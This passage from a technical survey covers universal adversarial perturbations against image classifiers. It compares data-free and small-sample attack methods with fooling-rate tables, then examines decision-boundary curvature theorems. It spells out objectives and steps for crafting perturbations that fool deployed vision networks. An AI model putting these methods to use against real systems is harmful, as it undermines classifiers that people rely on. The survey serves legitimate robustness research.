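The first five rows have an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The last has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, and its rate counts only images that the network labels correctly without a perturbation. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but small-batch gradient steps lead the older methods by too much to dismiss.

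These gradient steps also take little computation. A thousand steps on batches of 32 require 32,000 image gradients. One DeepFool step against ten rival labels takes eleven gradients, so a single pass of the iterative algorithm over 10,000 images could take 110,000 if every image needed one step. The genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues scores 50 candidates on 64 images for 64 generations, or about 205,000 classifications. Each classification takes less computation than a gradient, but Wang and colleagues still call the method computationally intensive. The searches are for attackers who lack the model's weights, since an attacker who has them has little reason to use anything but gradient steps.

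### How many images it takes

The iterative algorithm has some effect with far fewer images than the 10,000 used for its headline rates. With only 500 images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for GoogLeNet that changed the predicted labels of more than 30% of the validation images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so at least half of them had no example among the 500 images, and the perturbation still worked on kinds of objects it had never been fitted to. It was considerably weaker than the perturbation computed from 10,000 images, which reached 78.9% on the same network.

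Other methods work better with small sets of images. The singular-vector method needed 64 images to reach its fooling rate of over 60%. The query-based search of Wu and colleagues changed more than half of the labels on VGG-16 with 32 images, at its larger norm, and did better with more images. Weng and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet images used for gradient steps on ResNet-50 and found that it made little difference. As few as 100 images were enough for a high fooling rate, both in an untargeted attack and in one targeting the label "grey owl". The need for many images therefore seems to come from the iterative algorithm more than from universal perturbations as such.

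Statistics gives a partial account of why small samples can work. Lei and colleagues bound the difference between the average loss of a perturbation on N sampled inputs and its true average over the distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − η the difference is at most

C √( log(4/η) / 2N )

For η = 0.05, that is about 0.07C with 500 inputs and 0.015C with 10,000. The formula does not depend on the input size. But the bound holds only for a perturbation fixed before the inputs are drawn. An attacker fits v to the images in X, so v's success on them may be partly luck, and only a test on new images can show how much.

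Lei and colleagues prove a second bound for their eigenvector, which does depend on the sample. It limits the angle between the direction computed from N inputs and the direction that unlimited data would give. The bound depends on the input's dimension only through its logarithm, so going from an input of 64 numbers to an image of 150,528 would roughly double the number of samples needed, if nothing else changed. But the bound also depends on the gap between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues, and if no direction stands out, the number of samples needed can be enormous. Whether image classifiers have a direction that stands out depends on the shape of their decision boundaries, which can only be determined by measuring real networks.

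## Computing one without the training images

The attacks in the previous section start from a set X of images like those the classifier was built for. Anyone can download ImageNet, but the owner of a commercial model usually keeps the model's training images private. A data-free method computes a universal perturbation without any image from the model's training distribution.

A "data-free" attack does without the training images, but in nearly all of this work the attacker still has the model's weights. Unless stated otherwise, the fooling rates below are for the network whose weights the attacker used. Data-free methods may also use substitutes for the training images. The strictest methods give the network no input except the perturbation itself. Some add random noise with the same mean and range as the training images, which assumes that the attacker knows that mean and range. Others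 use artificial images or synthesise images from the model, and the most permissive use proxy data, which are real photographs from an unrelated collection.

Even a strict method may use real images to decide when to stop. The 2018 method GD-UAP, described below, regularly tests its perturbation on 1,000 random photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and stops when the fooling rate no longer improves. These photographs don't need labels, because the fooling rate measures only how often predictions change.

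### Overfiring the hidden layers

Without images there are no predictions to change, so the attacker needs another objective. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, look for the perturbation that by itself excites the network's convolutional layers as strongly as possible. They feed v alone to the network. Let m_i(v) be the mean activation in layer i, measured after the step that sets negative values to zero. The method minimises

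Loss = −log( m_1(v) · m_2(v) · … · m_K(v) ) subject to ‖v‖_∞ < ξ

where K is the number of convolutional layers. The search starts from random noise between −10 and 10, follows the gradient and clips v to the budget after each step.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms, so doubling the mean activation of any layer lowers the loss by log 2, however weak that layer was. If the loss added up the activations instead, the attacker could do well by strongly activating one layer and neglecting the rest. Mopuri, Garg and Babu found that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum.

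The researchers expected the damage to build up from layer to layer. If the perturbation makes a layer's filters respond to patterns that aren't there, the next layer works from misleading input and adds more errors. With the limit ξ set to 10, the perturbations changed 81.6% of labels on VGG-F and 80.9% on CaffeNet, but only 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. Random noise with the same limit changes 8 to 13%.

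Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) revised the method in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* and called it GD-UAP. They replaced the mean activation with the ℓ2 norm of the layer's activations, ‖l_i(v)‖₂, which gives more weight to the strongest activations. When both versions used real training images, the new objective scored 3.2 percentage points higher than the old one on average over three networks.

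Most pixels of the perturbation v soon reach the limit of ±10, after which clipping undoes the updates. GD-UAP therefore tracks the share of pixels at the limit. When that share stops growing, the algorithm halves v, which keeps the pattern and leaves room for further updates.

The most useful change was to add noise. A network that receives v alone gets numbers between −10 and 10, but in an attack v sits on top of a photograph whose numbers run up to 255. A pattern that excites the filters alone may do little next to a much stronger signal. GD-UAP can add Gaussian noise d, with the mean of the training images and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255:

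Loss = −Σ_d log( ‖l_1(d + v)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(d + v)‖₂ )

Mopuri and colleagues call this the range prior. Without it, GD-UAP changed 45.5% of labels on VGG-16 and 40.7% on VGG-19, slightly fewer than the 2017 method. Adding it raised the rates to 63.1% and 64.7%. On ResNet-152, the noise raised the rate only from 29.8% to 37.3%. When real training images replaced the noise, the same objective reached 66.7% on ResNet-152, about 29 points higher.

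### Why overfiring changes predictions

This objective doesn't use labels, so it isn't obvious why large activations should lead to wrong answers. One possible explanation is that networks are roughly linear near an image. If f(x) is the features in the last convolutional layer, linearity would mean f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + f(v), and a perturbation with a large f(v) would shift the features of every image by the same large amount.

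Mopuri and colleagues found that on VGG-16 the size of the shift in features, ‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖₂, was not close to ‖f(v)‖₂. But the two were strongly correlated during the search, which is enough for the method to work. The attacker can raise ‖f(v)‖₂ without any images, and the shift in the features of real images tends to rise with it.

The shift also grows with depth. In VGG-16, the change in the activations relative to their size on the clean image increased from layer to layer. At the input to the final classification layer, it tracked the fooling rate:

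| Perturbation on VGG-16 | Relative change in features | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.6% |
| GD-UAP, perturbation alone | 0.87 | 45.5% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.14 | 63.1% |
| GD-UAP, training images | 3.17 | 77.8% |

Four perturbations on one network are weak evidence for a general mechanism. A large shift also need not change the label if it is in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output. That may be why losses that act on the logits do better when images are available. With ImageNet training images, the small-batch gradient steps of the previous section reached 94.3% on VGG-16, compared with 77.8% for GD-UAP. But an objective without labels also applies to networks that don't classify, such as those that estimate depth.

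### Images synthesised from the model

A trained network contains some information about its training images, and an attacker can use the network to make substitutes for them. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, call these substitutes class impressions. The attacker picks a label, starts from a noise image and adjusts it by gradient steps until the network assigns it that label. The attacker repeats this for other labels, then uses the impressions to train a generator of perturbations with a loss that directly rewards wrong predictions.

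The class impressions gave higher fooling rates than GD-UAP's range prior on all five networks in the comparison below, by 2 points on AlexNet and 23 on ResNet-152. They also take more work, since a classifier with 1,000 labels needs at least 1,000 separately synthesised images before the generator can start training. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) takes a similar approach, with another kind of synthesised image, for small classifiers of digits, clothing and 32 by 32 colour pictures.

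### Unrelated photographs

A simpler option is to run the usual gradient steps on photographs from a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues tried this in their 2020 paper after finding that a network's logits for a perturbed image depend more on the perturbation than on the image. They reasoned that if the image acts mainly as noise, almost any image should work. They computed targeted perturbations for eight labels, with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10, from the ImageNet training set and from three proxy datasets. Two of these, MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, show everyday objects, and the third, Places365, shows scenes.

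On GoogLeNet, the targeted fooling rate was 59.9% with ImageNet, 59.8% with COCO, 58.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.0% with Places365. The standard deviation across the eight target labels was 5 to 8 points, so the rate depended far more on the label than on the photographs. On the other four networks, the rates with Pascal VOC and Places365 were within about 4 points of each other.

White images and Gaussian noise did worse than photographs, so the comparison with noise is only approximate. The objects in the pictures hardly matter, but the background apparently needs some property that photographs share, perhaps their edges and textures.

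This result also corrects an earlier conclusion. Mopuri and colleagues attacked networks trained on ImageNet by running the iterative algorithm on 10,000 images from Places-205, an older collection of scenes. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet fell from 78.5% with ImageNet images to 28.2%, and on CaffeNet from 93.1% to 73.1%. They concluded that methods which push images across decision boundaries need images from the training distribution. But the 2020 method changed 76.4% of GoogLeNet's labels using scene photographs. The need for matching images seems to come from the iterative algorithm, whose pushes depend on each image's label and nearest boundary, while a targeted loss pushes every image toward the same label.

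In 2020, Zhang and colleagues computed only targeted perturbations from proxy data, because the untargeted loss needs each image's correct label and a photograph from another collection may not show any of the classifier's classes. To compare these perturbations with untargeted attacks, they counted every changed label and averaged over the eight targets.

| Method | Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
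|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative algorithm | ImageNet | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Generator, Poursaeed and colleagues | ImageNet | – | 82.7% | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |
| Small batches, untargeted | ImageNet | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | – |
| GD-UAP, range prior | Noise | 87.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
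| Class impressions | Synthesised | 89.0% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Small batches, targeted | COCO | 89.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |

Several of the AlexNet figures come from CaffeNet, a close variant. Targeted perturbations computed from COCO photographs beat the 2016 algorithm, which used 10,000 ImageNet images, by about 14 points on both VGG networks. They fall 2 to 12 points short of the untargeted attack that uses ImageNet. The gap is widest on GoogLeNet, and there at least it comes mostly from the fixed target rather than the photographs, since the targeted attack reached 77.7% with ImageNet images, less than a point above its rate with COCO.

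### Artificial pictures

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) introduced the cosine loss compared in the previous section. The loss needs no labels, so an untargeted attack can be computed with any pictures. The strictly data-free version uses artificial jigsaw images, whose regions are large in some pictures and small in others, to imitate properties of natural images. With training images, 1,000 steps took about a minute on one graphics processor, compared with several hours for the iterative algorithm. The paper also describes stripes and checkerboards that fool networks without any optimisation, so the attacker needs neither images nor weights.

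Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, went back to the hidden layers. GD-UAP measures activations after the network has set the negative values to zero, so a filter with a slightly negative output gets no push at all. TRM-UAP, short for truncated ratio maximisation, works on the values before that step. It splits the output of layer i into a positive part C_i⁺ and a negative part C_i⁻ and maximises

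Σ_{i≤a} log ‖C_i⁺‖₂ − α Σ_{i≤b} log ‖C_i⁻‖₂

Shrinking the negative part pushes values just below zero above it, and the first term then increases them. The constant α balances the two terms. The limits a and b restrict the sums to the earlier layers, because Liu and colleagues expect those layers to detect simple features that most networks share. The formula reduces to GD-UAP when the first sum includes every layer and the second includes none.

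The search uses noise and jigsaw images as input, starting with simple ones and moving to more complex ones. Liu and colleagues argue that it would struggle to converge if it began with complex images.

### The perturbation as its own training image

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, take their substitute images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a half-finished perturbation contains patterns that a network recognises as different things. DenseNet-121 labelled one whole perturbation "safe" and labelled regions cut from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, repeats four steps:

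1. Add random noise to the current v to make one picture.
2. Cut ten random regions from this picture and enlarge each to full size. These are the substitute images x_1, …, x_10.
3. Add v to each x_n, then rotate the result slightly, rescale it or shuffle its blocks. Call this random change T.
4. Update v to increase the activations in the convolutional layers, as in GD-UAP.

The method also tries to concentrate on images that v has not yet affected. It compares the network's probabilities for T(x_n) with those for T(x_n + v), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_n, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The image's weight is w_n = 1/D_n, so an image on which v has little effect gets a large weight. The full loss is

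Loss = −Σ_n Σ_i log( w_n ‖l_i(T(x_n + v))‖₂ )

As written, this formula can't do what Lee and colleagues intend. The logarithm of a product is a sum, log w_n + log ‖l_i‖₂, so a weight that stays fixed during the update doesn't change the gradient. But their experiments on ResNet-152 show higher fooling rates with the weights than without, so the code presumably multiplies the logarithm by w_n instead.

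Lee and colleagues compared PSP-UAP with other data-free methods at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. These included AT-UAP (Li and colleagues, 2022), whose data-free version applies per-image attacks to random noise.

| Method | Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss (2021) | Jigsaws | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% |
| AT-UAP, data-free (2022) | Noise | 96.7% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 73.2% |
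| TRM-UAP (2023) | Noise and jigsaws | 93.5% | 85.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | Crops of the perturbation | 91.8% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% |

PSP-UAP has the highest average, 90.0%, mostly because of ResNet-152. It has the lowest rate of the four on GoogLeNet.

Small differences in this table are not very reliable. The same comparison gives GD-UAP 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, while the original paper reported 63.1% and 71.4%. Liu and colleagues had rerun GD-UAP because the original set-up differed from theirs, and the new figures may come from a similar rerun. The change of set-up raised GD-UAP's result on VGG-16 and lowered it on GoogLeNet, each by more than 25 points, which is more than the gap between any two rows of the table on any network.

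The comparison also leaves out the proxy-data attack. With COCO photographs, its average fooling rate over the same five networks is 86.1%, and its 79.9% on ResNet-152 is higher than every data-free rate in the table except PSP-UAP's. An attacker who can download a public photograph collection therefore gains little from using a data-free method. The strict methods are more interesting for showing that a network's weights alone contain enough information to fool it on most images.

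### Do data-free perturbations beat training images?

Lee and colleagues state that PSP-UAP surpasses even data-dependent methods, which use training images. They compared it with two of these, the version of AT-UAP that uses ImageNet and the stronger SGA-UAP (Xuannan Liu and colleagues, 2023). The table below compares PSP-UAP with SGA-UAP. The last two columns are averages over the other four networks, calculated from the published rates.

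| Network used to compute v | SGA-UAP, same network | PSP-UAP, same network | SGA-UAP, other four | PSP-UAP, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.4% | 91.8% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 | 97.7% | 94.7% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 94.0% | 85.7% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 92.1% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 70.1% |

Methods that use training images always do better on the network the attacker holds, by 2 to 11 points, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim to beat these methods holds only for transfer to other networks, where PSP-UAP leads SGA-UAP in four of five rows and AT-UAP in all five. That lead is useful to an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights.

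All of these comparisons use a budget of 10/255. Lee and colleagues also tested 8/255 and 16/255, but compared PSP-UAP only with TRM-UAP at those budgets. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increases PSP-UAP's rate on ResNet-50 from 66.4% to 94.9%.

The five networks date from 2012 to 2015. Lee and colleagues also tested two architectures from 2022, again without comparing against a data-dependent method. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, PSP-UAP changed 86.6% of labels and TRM-UAP 40.7%. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, PSP-UAP changed only 9.5% and TRM-UAP 6.7%, even with full access to the weights. These rates are about the same as those of random noise on the older networks. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to objectives designed for convolutional layers. If they are right, the result is little evidence of how well transformers would resist a universal perturbation designed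 for them.

PSP-UAP also relies on some training data. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose the number of crops and the ranges for rotation and rescaling. They also chose the share of convolutional layers to include in the loss for each network: all of them for AlexNet and the VGG networks, 55% for GoogLeNet, and 20% for Inception v3. A few settings can carry very little information about the images, so this probably explains only a small part of the results. The temperature, a setting used to calculate the weights, matters little. Using one temperature for every network lowered the ResNet-152 perturbation's average rate over all five networks from 79.3% to 77.2%, still above SGA-UAP's 74.1%. An attacker with no ImageNet images would have to choose the share of layers some other way, for example by testing on unrelated photographs.

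## Shared directions and the curvature of decision boundaries

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation from a few hundred images, from unrelated photographs or from no images at all, so the reason one vector works on most inputs must lie largely in the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed it to the geometry of the decision boundaries. In 2016 they argued that the boundaries near different images face in related directions. In 2017 they added that the boundaries also bend toward the images along certain directions.

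### Why random noise is so much weaker

On CaffeNet, a random vector with an ℓ2 norm of 2000 changes the predicted labels of about 10% of the validation images, while the universal perturbation changes 85% at the same norm. Other fixed vectors also do much worse than the universal perturbation, including the mean of the ImageNet images and a perturbation computed for one image and reused on all the others.

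Random noise is weak because the input has a large number of dimensions, d. Let r(x) again be the shortest vector from the image x to a decision boundary, and treat the boundary near x as flat. A vector v crosses the boundary only if its component along r(x) is at least as long as r(x). A random vector has no preferred direction, so its component along any given direction is only about 1/√d of its length. It therefore needs a length of roughly √d ‖r(x)‖₂ to cross.

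For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that √d ‖r(x)‖₂ is about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the budget, so the distance to the boundary, ‖r(x)‖₂, is only about 50. The 10% of images that noise affects are presumably much closer to a boundary.

The boundaries near different images must have related orientations, since a universal perturbation with a norm of 2000 is enough to fool the classifier on most images. If the orientations were unrelated, a fixed vector would be as likely to cross these boundaries as a random vector is to cross a fixed boundary, and even the best universal perturbation would need a norm near 20,000.

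### A subspace that holds most of the normals

The vector r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal, the direction in which the boundary faces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for n validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x_1)/‖r(x_1)‖₂ … r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖₂ ]

The singular values of N measure how strongly its columns align with each of a set of perpendicular directions, the singular vectors, in decreasing order. A linear classifier with two labels has one flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel and N has a single nonzero singular value. The singular values decay quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for randomly chosen unit vectors, which suggests that most of CaffeNet's normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions.

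If that is right, even a random vector from this subspace should fool the classifier more often than ordinary noise. The researchers drew a vector of norm 2000 at random from the span of the top 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute N. It changed the classifier's label for nearly 38% of them.

Flat boundaries can roughly account for that figure. A norm of 2000 is about 39 times the distance to the boundary. If an image's normal lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, a random vector of that norm from the subspace would have a component along the normal with a standard deviation of 3.9 times the distance to the boundary. This component would be long enough to cross the boundary for about 40% of images. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation for noise in all 150,528 dimensions predicts that almost no labels change, whereas 10% do. With one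 flat boundary per image, a random vector cannot cross more than half of the boundaries however long it is, because it points away from each boundary half the time.

The iterative algorithm reaches a higher fooling rate, 85%, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the difference to its choosing a specific direction from the subspace instead of a random one. A year later they concluded that the curvature of the decision boundaries was the larger part of the explanation.

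### The theorem for flat boundaries

The 2017 analysis states both ideas as theorems. For simplicity, it sets ‖r(x)‖₂ = 1 for every image, so lengths below are multiples of the distance to the boundary.

The flat-boundary theorem concerns a universal direction, so the sign of v may differ from image to image. It makes two assumptions about almost every image x:

1. The normals lie close to a subspace S of dimension m. If P_S is the projection onto S, then ‖P_S r(x)‖₂ ≥ 1 − τ for some small τ. (The paper writes ξ for τ.)
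2. Within a distance ρ of x, crossing the flat boundary changes the label. If ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ and |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, then x + v or x − v has a different label from x.

Under these assumptions, some vector v of length at most ρ works as a universal direction on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, where ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − τ)) and e ≈ 2.718.

For the proof, let v be drawn at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. The part of r(x) outside S is perpendicular to v, so only the part inside S, which has length at least 1 − τ, contributes to r(x)·v. A random unit vector in m dimensions has a component of typical size 1/√m along any fixed direction, and the chance that the component is smaller than δ/√(em) is at most δ. The length ρ is just large enough that a component of δ/√(em) gives a step of length 1, so a random v succeeds on each image with probability at least 1 − δ. The average share of images on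 which v succeeds is therefore also at least 1 − δ, and some particular v must succeed on at least that share.

The length in the theorem grows with √m, whereas the length random noise needs grows with √d, so the gain over noise is large only if m is small. For a linear classifier with L labels, the normals are differences of the weight vectors, which span at most L − 1 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that for deep networks the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are labels. They note that the guaranteed length is then too large to explain their measurements, and conclude that a model with flat boundaries leaves out something essential.

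### The theorem for curved boundaries

If an image is moved parallel to its nearest decision boundary, it never crosses that boundary when the boundary is flat. If the boundary bends toward the image, the image eventually crosses it, and the same happens in the opposite direction. In this literature, curvature is positive when the boundary bends toward the image and negative when it bends away.

To include bending, the model needs second derivatives. Let F be the score of the rival label minus the score of the image's own label, so that F is zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. Let H be the Hessian of F at the boundary point x + r(x), the matrix of its second derivatives, and let α = ‖∇F‖₂ / ‖r(x)‖₂. The curved model assumes that, for every v of length at most ρ,

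(v − r)ᵀ H (v − r) + α r·(v − r) ≥ 0 implies k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x)

where r stands for r(x). The paper prints this condition with ≤ in place of ≥, but its proof uses ≥, and only that version makes sense. A long step straight through a flat boundary makes the second term positive, and such a step should change the label.

The theorem also needs a subspace S of dimension m in which the boundary bends toward the images. Choose a random unit vector s from S and consider the plane that contains r and s. For almost every image, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of s, every vector u in that plane must satisfy

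uᵀHu / α ≥ κ ‖u‖₂²

The number κ is the minimum amount of bending. Under these assumptions there is a vector v with

‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ = (1/κ) √( 2 log(2/δ) / m ) + 1/√κ

that changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. This is a single vector added to every image, with no choice of sign, so the conclusion is stronger than the one for flat boundaries. The theorem also makes no assumption about the normals.

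The proof again draws v at random from S, this time as v = ρs. Substituting the minimum bending into the condition and multiplying out shows that the label changes whenever

κρ² + (1 − 2κ) ρ (s·r) − (1 − κ) ≥ 0

The first term is positive in every direction and grows with the square of the length. The second can be negative if s points away from the nearest boundary point. But in m dimensions s·r is rarely far below zero, and it falls below −√(2 log(2/δ)/m) with probability at most δ. The length ρ in the theorem makes the first term large enough to outweigh that worst case. As before, averaging over images then shows that some particular v does at least as well as a random one.

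### One image at distance 1

For m = 100, δ = 0.2 (a target of changing 80% of the labels) and τ = β = 0, the flat-boundary theorem guarantees a universal perturbation of length √271.8 / 0.2, or about 82. Random noise in 150,528 dimensions has a typical scale of 388.

This comparison understates the subspace's advantage, because noise typically reaches the boundary at a length of 388, whereas a length of 82 is guaranteed to work for 80% of images. If the boundaries are flat and either the perturbation or its negative may cross them, noise would need a length of about 1,530 to succeed on 80% of images. A random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace would need a length of about 40, roughly half the theorem's 82.

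If κ = 0.1 in the theorem for curved boundaries, the minimum bending corresponds to a circle of radius 5 that passes through the nearest boundary point. (The paper gives the radius as 1/κ, but the inequality in its proof gives 1/(2κ).) The image lies inside the circle, 1 from that point and 4 from the centre. A step perpendicular to the normal leaves the circle at length √(5² − 4²) = 3, and a step directly away from the nearest boundary point leaves it at length 9. Neither step would cross a flat boundary.

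The theorem gives a length of 10 × 0.215 + 3.16, or about 5.3. The table shows how the two guarantees change with the target and the subspace dimension.

| Share of labels to change | Dimension m | Flat boundary | Curved boundary, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 82 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 100 | 330 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 261 | 3.8 |

A perturbation can cross a flat boundary only through its component along the normal. That component shrinks as m grows, so the guarantee gets worse. If the boundaries are curved, the component matters only because it might point the wrong way, and a larger m helps by making it smaller. But a larger m also requires the boundary to bend toward the images across more dimensions.

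The value κ = 0.1 is only an illustration. For the ImageNet networks, where the budget is about 39 times the distance to the boundary, much gentler bending would be enough. With m = 100, the theorem guarantees 80% at that length if κ is about 0.008, which corresponds to a circle with a radius about 64 times the distance to the boundary. But the quadratic model would have to hold out to 39 times that distance, and a second derivative at one boundary point gives little information about the boundary so far away.

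### Vectors drawn from the curved subspace

The theorem for curved boundaries implies that if a subspace of shared positive curvature exists, random vectors from it should be universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried constructing perturbations this way for LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes.

They found the nearest boundary point to each of 100 training images and computed the Hessian there, restricted to directions along the boundary. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the boundary bends most toward the images on average. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary had clearly positive average curvature along random directions in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors, provided the subspace was small.

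They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to one fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool most images. These vectors changed nearly 85% of the validation labels. The iterative algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a comparable rate. Random vectors of the same norm from the subspace of normals changed far fewer labels. This comparison is the best evidence that curvature explains something the flat account does not.

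The result also explains why the iterative algorithm produces nearly perpendicular perturbations when the images are shuffled. Two random vectors from a subspace of moderate dimension are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers found normalised inner products below 0.1 here too. The subspaces of different networks overlap to some extent, which is relevant to whether perturbations transfer between them.

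For larger networks, the 2017 paper shows cross-sections of the decision boundary instead of reporting fooling rates. In the plane of r(x) and a universal perturbation from the iterative algorithm, CaffeNet's boundary bends sharply toward the image, although the algorithm does not use curvature. Cross-sections along random directions are almost flat.

The LeNet test also used a generous budget, one fifth of the norm of effective noise, which is twice the fraction that the 2000 budget represents on ImageNet. The evidence for the full chain, from measured curvature to a subspace to a fooling rate, comes from this small network with ten labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call curvature the governing factor in robustness to universal perturbations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from that experiment.

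### Most of the boundary is flat

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) reports the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet and for Network-in-Network, a convolutional network from 2013. Principal curvatures measure how much the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the most curved one. For both networks, the great majority were close to zero, and only a few directions had substantial curvature, positive or negative.

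These few directions recur from image to image. The researchers took the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the ones the images had in common. At 1,000 boundary points near unseen images, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along these common directions than along random ones.

They then formed a subspace from the 200 strongest common directions. LeNet was far more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise perpendicular to it. They also measured how much of various vectors lies inside it:

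| Vector | LeNet | Network-in-Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Per-image adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Each entry is the length of the vector's projection onto the subspace divided by the vector's full length. The 0.25 for noise is about the value expected by chance, √(200/3072) ≈ 0.255. Per-image perturbations are concentrated in the curved subspace, while natural differences between images lie mostly outside it.

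Fawzi and colleagues found that the curvature near natural images is biased overall toward negative values, so the boundary bends away from the images more than toward them. (One table in the paper has the opposite sign from the text, but both may describe the same shape, because the sign depends on the order in which the two scores are subtracted.) A negative average doesn't contradict the curved theorem, which only requires a subspace of positive curvature that many images share, but it does mean that positive curvature is the exception.

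*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), examines two residual networks on CIFAR-10, each trained both naturally and adversarially (on images that an attack has already perturbed). It measures curvature for the smaller network on 50 test images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The mean curvature tended to be negative for the naturally trained network, which agrees with earlier measurements.

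Paiton and colleagues also built a subspace for each image by repeatedly searching for the nearest boundary in a direction perpendicular to all those already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions. In the naturally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about 50 directions. The boundary was more curved within these subspaces than within random ones, and its mean curvature again tended to be negative.

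Most of the close directions in this sample were not positively curved. But the researchers built each subspace for a single image and did not test whether the directions of different images coincide. So the premise of the curved theorem, a shared subspace with positive curvature, remains untested on these newer networks.

### What the curvature numbers measure

These measurements do not fully support the theorem's assumption. The theorem requires curvature of at least κ in most directions of S, for almost every image, and in every direction of the plane through r(x), including r(x) itself. The LeNet experiment measures curvature only along the boundary and reports an average over directions, which can be positive even if the curvature is negative in many of them.

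For many networks, "curvature" is also an approximation. Networks often use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their scores are piecewise linear. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at corners, and the exact curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the corners. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in an appendix to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that they and the earlier studies compute curvature from the difference between gradients at nearby points, which in effect smooths the corners. The result can depend on how far apart the points are. This is a reasonable way to describe the boundary's shape at a coarser scale, which is the relevant scale for a perturbation that travels dozens of times the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues leave large-scale tests of networks with activations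 like ReLU to future work.

Where a boundary between cats and dogs bends toward the cats, it bends away from the dogs. For one vector to exploit positive curvature for both, the boundary near the cat pictures and the boundary near the dog pictures must be different pieces that bend in opposite ways. An easier arrangement is possible with many labels, where the region of one label surrounds the others along certain directions and most perturbed images end up in it, as the next section describes.

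Both theorems give only sufficient conditions. Small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries bend toward the images in a shared subspace, but the converse doesn't follow. The linear classifier with 1,000 labels from the beginning has flat boundaries, and one long enough vector can still change 99.9% of its labels. Curvature is one explanation of how such a vector can be short, but a network with large gradients that all point in similar directions would also have short universal perturbations.

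### Bounds from margins and gradients

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) build a theory on that alternative in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They object that the 2017 assumptions are hard to verify in practice because they refer to the closest boundary point of an arbitrary input. Their own theory uses quantities computable from the classifier's scores and gradients at ordinary inputs.

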